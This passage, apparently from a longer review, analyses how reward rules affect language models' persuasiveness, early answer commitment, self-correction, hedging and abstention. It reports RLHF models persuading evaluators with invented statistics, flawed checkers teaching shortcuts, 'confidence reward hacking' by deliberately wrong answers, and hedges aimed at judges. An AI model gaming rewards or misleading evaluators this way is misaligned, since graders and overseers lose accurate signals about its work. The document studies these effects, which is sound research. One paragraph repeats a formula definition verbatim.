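Imitating persuasive arguments raised the effect by 0.30 standard deviations, while IPO added only 0.03. With about 175 people in each group, the 95 percent interval for the IPO estimate is roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so a modest benefit remains possible. IPO is also a weak test of outcome rewards because it never scores new responses from the policy, and its preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments the model had just learned to imitate.

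The experiment shows that a model can become more persuasive without any reward. Wen and colleagues compared the finished model with the model fine-tuned on examples, rather than with an untrained one, so they did not attribute to reinforcement learning what the model had learned by imitation.

Training can reward persuasion at each turn rather than only at the end of a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each turn would change a person's belief. Within a single reply, though, the opening words still get the same score as everything after them.

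### Locating the persuasion in the response

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Chandna and colleagues measured which part of a response persuaded people. In several published examples, the starting model and the trained model both begin with "I think Answer B is right." Stating the answer first may affect the argument that follows, but that shared sentence can't explain why evaluators believed one model more than the other. The invented statistics and selected quotations come later in these examples. A few chosen examples can't rule out an effect from other early sentences, such as the second.

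The transcripts from the human study could provide better evidence. For 200 of the 250 questions in each comparison, Wen and colleagues chose a balanced mix of cases where both models were right and cases where both were wrong. Each question had only two options, so when both models were wrong, they must have picked the same answer. Each comparison should therefore contain about 100 pairs of arguments for the same wrong answer, with one argument from before RLHF and one from after.

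An easy first step would be to cut both arguments in a pair after one sentence, then two, and so on, and score each version with the reward model. If the trained model's argument already scores much higher after its first sentence of reasoning, the opening contributes to the reward. If it pulls ahead only after a quotation or statistic, the opening contributes little by itself. Qi and colleagues cut preference data in a similar way, although they trained new reward models on the shortened responses. A reward model trained on complete responses may score fragments inaccurately, and its scores may not match people's preferences.

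The swap test would measure the effect on people. Exchanging the first sentence after the stated answer within each pair gives four versions of the argument:

| First sentence of reasoning | Rest of the argument | What the version measures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | False approvals before RLHF |
| Trained model | Starting model | Effect of the new opening alone |
| Starting model | Trained model | Effect of the new body alone |
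| Trained model | Trained model | False approvals after RLHF |

New evaluators would judge the versions under the same three-minute limit, and each would see only one version of a question. If the trained model's opening raised false approvals even when followed by the old body, the cause would be a direct or framing effect of the opening. If the trained model's body produced nearly the whole increase with the old opening, the opening would have little effect on the evaluators.

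The test would need more judgments than the original study collected. With the general reward model, false approvals rose by 23.5 points. If the opening accounts for a quarter of that, its effect is about 6 points. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 3 points would take roughly 550 judgments of each version, or five to six for each of the 100 pairs.

Existing transcripts cannot reveal steering, which would require forcing each opening and generating new arguments.

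## Answers fixed early in the response

In several of the published arguments for a chosen answer, the model named that answer in its first sentence. Stating the answer early commits the response, because the rest of the text has to fit what the reader has already seen. A promise to give three reasons has the same effect. A model can also settle on an answer without writing it, then produce pages of reasoning that no longer affect the result. Researchers call both of these commitment. A stated answer is visible in the text, but detecting an unstated one requires interrupting the model or examining its probabilities.

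### Errors that follow from a first word

OpenAI's chat models of 2023 tended to answer yes-or-no questions before explaining their answers. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 such questions, 500 each on prime numbers, the colleges of US senators, and flight connections between cities. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98.4 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 95.7 percent of GPT-4's. After a wrong answer, both models always added a justification. For instance, GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and stated that it equals 13 × 745, which is 9,685.

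The researchers then asked each model about each of its false claims in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognized 67 percent as false, and GPT-4 recognized 87 percent. Many of these errors therefore seem to come from having to support the first word rather than from missing knowledge. The correct reply to the follow-up questions was generally "no", however, so a habit of saying no would inflate both figures. The proposed explanation is that a transformer does too little computation before each token to test a large number for primality, so the first token is partly a guess, and the model then continues from text that includes it.

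GPT-4 answered only 16.6 percent of the original questions correctly. This is a poor measure of its ability, because all the questions in each set had the same correct answer and a consistent bias could make it fail the whole set. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to 10 percent or less on primes and 30 percent or less on flights. If an automatic checker graded these answers, starting with reasoning would have a large advantage over starting with "Yes" or "No", so an outcome reward should discourage answering first. A grader that prefers direct answers could have the opposite effect.

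Early errors also predict later ones in longer texts. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters was 1.28 times as likely to make an unsupported claim right after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. This ratio rose with model size, reaching 2.85 at 8 billion parameters. Part of the effect comes from topics the model knows nothing about. Among responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio rose only from 1.08 to 1.71. Even in these responses, neighboring claims may share a difficult subtopic, and the ratio can grow just because larger models make fewer errors after a correct claim.

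### Fewer continuations from the first token

Stating an answer is an extreme case of something that happens in every response, since each token makes some continuations less likely. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how many remain with the branching factor,

B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy of the whole response and N is its length in tokens. B is the number of equally likely options per token that would produce the same uncertainty.

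In most comparisons, models after instruction tuning and RLHF had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base versions. At the start of the response, the difference could reach a factor of ten, from about 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, those values give roughly 250,000 equally likely beginnings for the base model (12⁵) and two or three for the tuned model (1.2⁵).

The branching factor usually keeps falling as a response gets longer, even in base models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the text with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and tuned models. So a model's own text narrows the range of likely next tokens even without reinforcement learning, and tuning mainly affects how narrow that range is at the start and how quickly it first shrinks.

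They also tested whether a tuned model's words can narrow a base model's continuations. The base version of Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response, but wherever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word instead. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor then fell quickly on general instructions and more slowly on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The large model's weights didn't change, so the borrowed words must have steered it. They made its text more predictable, but that doesn't mean the text would earn a higher reward. The experiment that made Olmo begin with "Okay" is better evidence that an opener can steer a model towards higher-scoring text, because the answers were checked.

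Most of the narrowing may come from fine-tuning on example responses rather than from rewards. In one public series of checkpoints, tested on story writing, this fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and PPO then lowered it to 2.17. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for 1.70 of the total drop of 1.88. The split depends on the training recipe, though. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, DPO reduced the branching factor by 25.6 percent and fine-tuning reduced it by 14.9 percent.

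One of their results is harder to accept as evidence of commitment. They cut off a reasoning model's response at the 25th or the 200th token and had the model write a new continuation from there. Accuracy dropped at both points, which they took as a sign that the model was already committed to its original continuation. But a new continuation from the same policy has the same distribution as the original one. Averaged over all prefixes, the expected reward after the prefix equals the expected reward from the prompt, so resampling alone can't lower accuracy. The drop must have another cause, such as different sampling settings or a selected set of starting responses.

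### Interrupting a model to see its answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measure a settled preference directly from the model's probabilities. For a yes-or-no question they compute

δ = log P(yes | text so far) − log P(no | text so far)

where each probability covers a fixed set of phrasings. The answer counts as settled at the first token where δ favors the eventual answer by at least 2, equivalent to 88 percent confidence, provided the preference doesn't switch before the answer appears in the text.

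Qwen3-4B-Instruct filled in a five-line form that ended with a verdict. When asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, it gave the verdict after 43 tokens on average, and the answer had settled 17 tokens earlier. When asked which of two sums was larger, it gave the verdict after 37 tokens, and the answer had settled 31 tokens earlier, almost at the start. The model got 16 percent of those comparisons wrong, and δ tracked the answer the model was about to give, whether right or wrong. Under this definition, a settled answer always comes before the written verdict, so only the length of the lead is informative, and some of that length may come from filling in the form. Altering the model's internal activity shifted δ without reliably changing the written verdict, so δ is better for predicting the answer than for controlling it.

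Free-form reasoning needs a different experimental design. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut a chain of thought after each sentence, add an end-of-reasoning marker and a prompt for the final answer, and record the model's answer and confidence. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises this confidence most. Every chain has such a sentence, so the important measurement is how sharp the rise is. In gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest and came 43 to 68 percent of the way through the reasoning, depending on the benchmark. In Google's gemma-4-26B, it often came after only 13 to 23 percent.

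To test whether the text after the boundary matters, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems and checked whether the answer survived.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, alterations before the boundary | Answer unchanged, alterations after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Text after the boundary clearly matters less than text before it, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers altered text before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, including any passage in which the model might have caught the error. The model also still uses some of the later text, since altering half of the numbers there changes 28 percent of the answers.

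Scalena and colleagues also trained a small classifier to detect the boundary from the model's internal activity and stopped the reasoning there. In the best cases, this cut the typical chain of thought by 55 percent. Stopping early reduces accuracy somewhat. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a quick stopping rule saved 39 percent of the tokens and kept 89 percent of the full accuracy, while a more cautious one saved 26 percent and kept 98 percent.

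Their sample leaves out every problem that the model answered correctly without reasoning, so it excludes many answers that may have been settled before the reasoning began. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, looked for such early answers with a single question: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away? The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. When the model was allowed to reason first for up to 4,096 tokens, 85 to 100 percent of the sampled responses were still wrong under each of five system prompts.

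This shows that reasoning did not repair the answer, but not that the answer came first. To test the timing, Jo used a second model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. Just before Qwen3-8B stated its recommendation, the second model's answer was "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated texts. It was also "walk" for five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving. These numbers are too small to prove much, and the short distance in the prompt itself suggests walking. The tool was also sensitive to wording. On a basic check, it succeeded in 2 of 16 cases with one version of the question and 11 of 16 with another.

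Jo cites stronger evidence from Cox and colleagues (2026). On most of their tasks, they could predict the final answer well from internal activity at the last token before the reasoning, and they changed the answer in more than half of cases by altering that activity.

Early settling can also hide evidence that the model still has. *The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, 2026) examined image-based multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly, scoring the options after each quarter of the reasoning. In 33.8 percent of these errors, the wrong option ranked first by the midpoint and stayed there. An option can rank first without much confidence; after the first quarter, the wrong option's average score was only 0.285, against 0.266 for the correct one. The sample contains only errors, so it can't show whether correct answers settle later.

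The ranking was also reversible. Pan and colleagues replaced the image with blank, blurred or unrelated ones and found that, even at the end of the reasoning, the original image supported the correct option more than the wrong one. When they shifted some of the model's attention from the text to the image as it wrote its answer, accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points across six models and five benchmarks.

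### Comparisons before and after reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments examine finished models, so they don't show whether an outcome reward caused the answers to be fixed early. The mathematics gives no general reason to expect this, since an answer checker gives the same reward whether the answer is fixed in the first sentence or the last. Training should favor fixing the answer early only where doing so makes correct answers more likely or lets the model exploit a shortcut.

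Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the change during training. They cut the reasoning after each token k and computed p_k, the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. Their score for a chain of T tokens is

CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities. A score near zero means that the answer was about as likely before the reasoning as after it. If the probability jumps from 10 to 90 percent halfway through, the score is about 0.18 in natural logarithms.

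The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and mathematics. The score fell on 19 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It did not fall on about half of the tasks, so outcome rewards evidently don't push answers earlier as a rule. They also trained the model to answer without reasoning. Direct answers were about 5 points more accurate on the tasks where the reasoning had become both unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to use. On the remaining tasks, answers with reasoning were 18 points more accurate. The model seems to have kept using its reasoning mainly where it helped.

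Earlier training can reverse the trend. On eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model before applying the same reinforcement learning. The score ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the explanations, and accuracy was also higher. The reward was the same in both cases, so it can't by itself determine when answers settle.

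A flawed reward has a clearer effect. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and a checker that also accepted any number divisible by 5. A model that learns this can pick its answer before doing any mathematics. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at several points, sampled answers and used the agreement among them as a measure of confidence. When they compared a response that passed only because of the flaw with one that passed legitimately, the first had higher confidence 94 percent of the time. In a similar experiment with code, the figure was 74 percent.

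The same pattern appeared without any flawed training when the prompt said a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number. In that case, the measure ranked 70 percent of pairs correctly. It looks as if any shortcut makes the answer settle early, and a flawed outcome reward is one way to teach a model to take shortcuts.

Other comparisons measure how closely the answer depends on the reasoning, which is related to when the answer is fixed. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that the reasoning of vision-language models often became less faithful during reinforcement learning, according to a judging model. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites several studies in which outcome-based training raised accuracy without making the reasoning matter more to the answer. These results support a weaker link between reasoning and answer more than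 they support early commitment, because an answer can be inconsistent with the reasoning before it and still have been fixed late.

### Rewards for changing course

An outcome reward can also favor reconsidering an answer over committing to it. Suppose a mistake has left the model with a 20 percent chance of success, and writing "Wait" leads it to recheck its work, which raises that chance to 50 percent. "Wait" then has an advantage of +0.30. After a sound step, when the model already has a 95 percent chance of success, the advantage of "Wait" can be at most +0.05.

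*DeepSeek-R1* describes a trend in this direction. Its experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from text prediction to reinforcement learning without first imitating example solutions. During training, a set of ten words including "wait", "mistake" and "check" gradually became more frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

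A reasoning model can write "wait" and recheck its answer without correcting a mistake. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) marked every place where eight reasoning models reached a possible answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90 percent of the passages between one answer and the next confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models under 2 percent replaced a wrong answer with the right one. The text after the first answer took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Such checking can persist through training because, without a penalty for length, rechecking a correct answer does not lower the reward.

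Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, better first answers contributed 7.7 points of improvement and later corrections 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3.

These results are compatible with DeepSeek's. Both models had learned to imitate long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 before their reinforcement learning started, so they already had the habit that R1-Zero had to acquire. The method also misses any change of approach before the first answer, so a model that drops a bad approach halfway through will seem to have a better first try. Scalena and colleagues found revisions of this kind. When they interrupted gpt-oss-20b before the commitment boundary, it often gave a confident answer that it later abandoned, and chains with such revisions were more than twice as long as those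 that went directly to the final answer.

Imitation alone may not teach a model to correct itself. In 2023, Zhang, Press and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on solutions that include a mistake, an acknowledgment of it and a new attempt. Kang and colleagues later tried a similar approach, varying the share of training solutions that contained a successful correction from 0 to 100 percent. At every share, a wrong answer was followed by a correct one only 5 to 6 percent of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and about 4 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers could test whether outcome rewards do better by interrupting successive checkpoints of a model like R1-Zero and counting how often a confident wrong answer is followed by a correct one.

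## Hedging and guessing under different reward rules

When a model is uncertain of its answer, it can write "I don't know", add a hedge such as "probably", or state its confidence as a number. Whether training encourages any of these depends on the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer. Changing one of those rewards can make training discourage a behavior it previously encouraged, or encourage one it previously discouraged.

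### The confidence at which guessing stops paying

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering earns on average

u = p − λ(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and abstaining scores 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for guessing is u = p − λ(1 − p), which is above zero when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Under the usual RLVR rule, λ is 0, so u equals p and guessing is never worse than abstaining. At λ = 1 the model should abstain when p is below 0.5, and at λ = 3 when p is below 0.75.

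The same calculation gives the advantage of opening with an abstention. A hypothetical model answers directly, without reasoning first. It begins with "I don't know" 10 percent of the time, and its other responses are right 60 percent of the time. If abstaining earns 0 and the other responses earn u on average, the expected reward before the first word is 0.9u, so "I don't know" has an advantage of −0.9u.

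| Cost of a wrong answer (λ) | Abstain below this confidence | Average reward for answering | Advantage of opening with "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.54 |
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.2 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | +0.54 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −3.4 | +3.06 |

With λ = 0, training directly discourages abstaining only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. If every response in a GRPO group is wrong or an abstention, they all score 0 and the question contributes no gradient. Training on other questions can still make the model abstain less on these, because the weights are shared.

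A checker that scores only the final answer gives "probably 42" the same reward as "certainly 42", so it does not directly encourage or discourage verbal hedging.

### Training with a price on errors

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models with this three-part reward and called the method Reinforced Hesitation. In their main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B solved logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The prompt allowed the answer "I don't know", and λ was almost the only difference between runs.

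With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15 percent of the puzzles wrong. With λ between 1 and 5, it abstained on 5 to 10 percent of the easier puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of the harder ones. Accuracy on the puzzles it answered rose from 84 percent at λ = 0 to 95 percent at λ = 1 and over 99 percent at λ = 10.

The model took time to learn this selectivity. At λ = 10, abstention on the easier puzzles jumped to 97 percent around step 80, then fell to 10 percent by step 300. At λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything, which the threshold alone does not explain. The λ = 10 model averages +0.559 when each error is penalized by 20, so answering selectively scores higher than never answering, which earns zero. A likely reason for the universal abstention is that once every response in a group abstains, all the rewards are equal and provide no training signal.

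Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of the MATH dataset. The last three columns of the table show their results under different penalties for errors.

| λ in training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither (%) | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 | 0.89 | 0.77 | −0.25 |
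| 1 | 87.6 | 6.25 | 6.2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.75 | 34.4 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The model gave up roughly the answers it should have, given the thresholds. Raising λ from 0 to 1 removed 5.2 points of wrong answers and 1 point of right ones, so about 16 percent of the lost answers would have been right. Raising λ from 1 to 10 removed 3.5 points of wrong answers and 24.7 points of right ones, so about 88 percent of the lost answers would have been right, which lies between the thresholds of 50 and 91 percent. The match is approximate because these are differences between separately trained models.

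In these experiments, the model abstains at the end, in place of a final answer, but the reasoning before that shares the reward and seems to matter a good deal. When the researchers let the λ = 1 puzzle model try again after each abstention, up to 64 times, abstentions fell from 19.5 to 0.5 percent and right answers rose from 77.5 to 92.5 percent. The model had often abstained because one line of reasoning failed on a puzzle that another would solve.

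Describing the penalty in the prompt affected abstention much less than training with it. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1 percent of questions and answered more than 10 percent incorrectly. The researchers blame training that rewards any answer over none. Overconfidence could also explain the result, because a model that believes it is 99.5 percent likely to be right should answer even with a 100-point penalty. When a model was trained on MATH with the penalty stated in each prompt, its abstention rate varied with the penalty, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

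### Hedges aimed at a judge

Graders that read the wording can create the opposite problem. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to write long image captions. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, lists the differences between each caption and a reference caption, checks them against the image and marks the errors. The reward falls with the number and severity of the errors.

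Such a judge can reward vagueness. "The awning is green" may be false, while "the awning is green or blue" is harder to fault. Suppose the model would be wrong about the color 40 percent of the time, and the judge counts a hedge as an equally serious error in a share q of cases. Hedging then has a lower expected penalty whenever q is below 0.4. The judge is instructed to count a hedge as an error if the image is clear, but it may not do so every time.

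The designers therefore added a separate penalty, which multiplies the reward by

exp(−0.1 × number of excess hedges)

Each excess hedge leaves about 0.905 of the reward, and five leave 0.607. The caption gets one free hedge for every 90 words.

Captions from the model trained with the hedging penalty contained 0.89 hedges per 100 words, compared with 1.75 for the model trained without it. In a 250-word caption, that is about two hedges compared with four. The penalized model hedged slightly less than the rate allowed without penalty, which was one hedge per 90 words, or 1.11 per 100.

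This is good evidence that the penalty reduces hedging, but weaker evidence that the judge's rewards had encouraged it. The paper doesn't report how often the model hedged before reinforcement learning, and the model may already have learned to hedge that often by imitating captions written by Gemini. The count also relies on a fixed list of expressions, including "around", which in a caption can describe where people are standing rather than express uncertainty.

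With the penalty, the model stopped hedging but showed no sign of making more false claims on 160 test images. False claims fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, while missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. On a larger set of 3,000 images, however, the captions' excess of errors over the reference captions grew from 0.52 to 0.68.

A model can also be cautious by leaving things out. In comparison runs, the judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10 and was told to penalize strategic hedging, and to penalize false claims more than omissions. The captions became much shorter, with fewer false claims and more missing facts. This resembles applying the abstention rule to each detail, so that the model mentions only what it is sure enough about. A penalty that counts hedges cannot detect these omissions, because they add no hedging words to the caption.

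### Rewards for stated confidence

Reward models trained on human preferences tend to push the other way. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2024) found that such models favored responses with a high stated confidence score, regardless of quality. This evidence concerns numerical scores more than words like "perhaps", but it is consistent with Kimi K2's preference for confident answers.

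A reward can instead encourage accurate confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training in which the model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. Under the ordinary rule, f is always 1 and g is always 0, so the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

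One remedy, which Damani and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome:

f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)²  and  g(c) = −c²

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence c equals p. This maximum is p², so answers that are more likely to be right always have a higher maximum expected reward.

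The constant 1 in f is essential. Without it, an honest model with a 60 percent chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.24, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence near zero gets almost 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. They found that it can happen on practical datasets, where the model gives up on some questions, and that schemes designed to prevent it were resistant to it.

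They also connect these rewards to the abstention rule. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of t/(1 − t), the model should abstain when its confidence is below t. If the model instead states a confidence and answers whenever t is below it, stating 70 percent is like agreeing in advance to answer at every threshold up to 70 percent. Averaging the resulting reward over many values of t rewards honest confidence, and weighting each t by 2(1 − t) gives exactly the pair of formulas above.

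Their theory treats the answer and the confidence as a single choice, but their order affects what the early tokens do. Suppose the model states its confidence first. Being right then earns more than being wrong by

f(c) − g(c) = 2c

After an opening confidence of 90 percent, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is 1.8. After an opening confidence of 10 percent, it is 0.2, so the later tokens get a much weaker push toward the right answer. Without the constant, the difference becomes 2c − 1, and the reward favors a wrong answer after any opening confidence below 50 percent. An early expression of doubt could therefore affect how the later text is trained, even if no grader favors or penalizes doubt itself. This follows from the formulas, and an experiment could test it by asking for the confidence before the reasoning in some runs and after it in others.

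Tan and colleagues also ordered their reward schemes from those that favor overconfidence to those that favor underconfidence, and models trained with schemes nearer the overconfident end tended to be more overconfident than the others. The ordinary right-or-wrong reward is at the overconfident end, as the limit of a series of such schemes. It never penalizes overconfidence, though it does not itself reward it.

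### When hedging means dividing the odds

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, November 2026) reported that reinforcement learning "turns hedging into decisions". Hedging here means dividing probability between two actions, as when a model picks one tool 57 percent of the time and another 43 percent, rather than using words like "maybe".

The experiment used small models trained from scratch on 9 million simple text games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest four times out of five, unless the lock has changed, in which case only a hammer works. If the lock changes 5 percent of the time, the chance that it has changed is 21 percent after the key fails once and 57 percent after it fails twice. The hammer becomes the better choice when that chance exceeds 44 percent.

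| Failures of the key | Chance that the lock has changed | Picks the hammer before reinforcement learning | Picks the hammer afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model reproduced the odds in its training games almost exactly. Afterward, it moved toward the better action, because the expected reward is linear in the probability of picking the hammer. The best probability is therefore 0 or 1 unless the two actions are equally good.

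The same calculation applies to a first word. If "Yes" is right 57 percent of the time and "No" 43 percent, a right-or-wrong reward is highest when the model always says "Yes". Its answers then look certain, and asking the question repeatedly no longer reveals its uncertainty. This could be part of why models settle on answers early, even if no grader prefers a confident tone. Large language models may not go as far as these small ones.

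The shift also required the better action to be common enough for the model to find it during training. When the switch to the hammer appeared in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer in the games, none of 90 runs learned it on the standard budget, and training made it even rarer. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a run had about an even chance of learning the switch when the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with the hammer was around 35. Reinforced Hesitation might have a similar problem with a model that almost never writes "I don't know", which may be one reason it helps that the prompt mentions the option.

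### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with factual questions from many fields. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate is therefore a share of the questions a model failed, which may be answerable.

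Among leading models in October and November 2026, this rate ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Astra figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which also reports 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

A model can have a high hallucination rate without guessing recklessly. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score on the test, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer (the λ = 1 rule). It got 79 percent right and had a net score of 67, so about 12 percent of its answers were wrong and 9 percent of the questions got a partial answer or none. Wrong answers therefore made up about 57 percent of the questions it didn't get right. That is its hallucination rate, and it is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's, although Claude Fable 5.2 was right on roughly 87 percent of the questions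 it attempted. A model that answers only when it is more than half sure will still be wrong sometimes, and if it knows a great deal, those errors can make up most of its few failures.

The rates also do not show what caused them. When it introduced the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading without a penalty for errors gives models and their developers an incentive to attempt every question. That argument is consistent with the calculation, but example responses and knowledge can also change the rate. The small model LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8 percent, so a low rate does not require much knowledge.

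Comparisons over time also need care. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent with GPT-6 Astra. The later figure of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a revised question set, after the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so it does not show that the newer model guesses more.

### Does an opening hedge protect the rest?

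At the start of a response, the position of a hedge matters as much as the number of hedges, because a single sentence such as "I may be wrong about some of this" covers every claim after it. *ClaimDiff-RL* counts hedges across the whole caption without recording where they fall, and Reinforced Hesitation always puts the abstention at the end. The closest hint comes from Baldo and colleagues' counseling model, where one of the automatically written penalties targeted self-protective disclaimers before an observation. That suggests the policy was putting hedges ahead of its claims, but it does not show that the reward model scored those claims more leniently.

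Whether an opening hedge pays depends on how the grader treats it. Suppose a response makes n claims, each false with probability e, and the grader normally deducts 1 for a false claim. If an opening hedge reduces each deduction by s but costs d because the grader dislikes doubt, it pays when

n × e × s > d

If a response makes ten claims with a 10 percent error rate, and a broad opening hedge reduces the penalty for each error by 0.3, the hedge reduces the total penalty by 0.3 on average. It therefore raises the expected reward unless the grader deducts more than 0.3 for the hedge itself. The benefit is larger in long responses because they contain more claims. A penalty based on the number of hedges could even favor this strategy, since *ClaimDiff-RL*'s free allowance covers one broad hedge at the start but not a hedge on each doubtful claim. However, a judge that checks claims one at a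 time, as in that system, may give little weight to a general disclaimer.

Readers infer different levels of confidence from the same hedge, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents a phrase such as "I believe" as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. A hedge may therefore soften one grader's verdict but not another's.

A swap test could directly measure how much a hedge protects a false claim. Each response would contain one known false claim and appear in four versions: with no hedge, with a general hedge at the start, with the same hedge at the end, and with a hedge attached to the false claim. Graders would mark each claim and then score the whole response. If they excused the false claim more often when the general hedge came at the start than at the end, the opening hedge would be changing how they read what follows.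 Versions with the false claim corrected would show how much the hedge alone lowers the score.

Forcing a model to hedge and then letting it write the rest of the answer would test whether the hedge steers what follows. The text after a hedge might be more careful, or it might contain more unsupported claims because the hedge already qualifies them.
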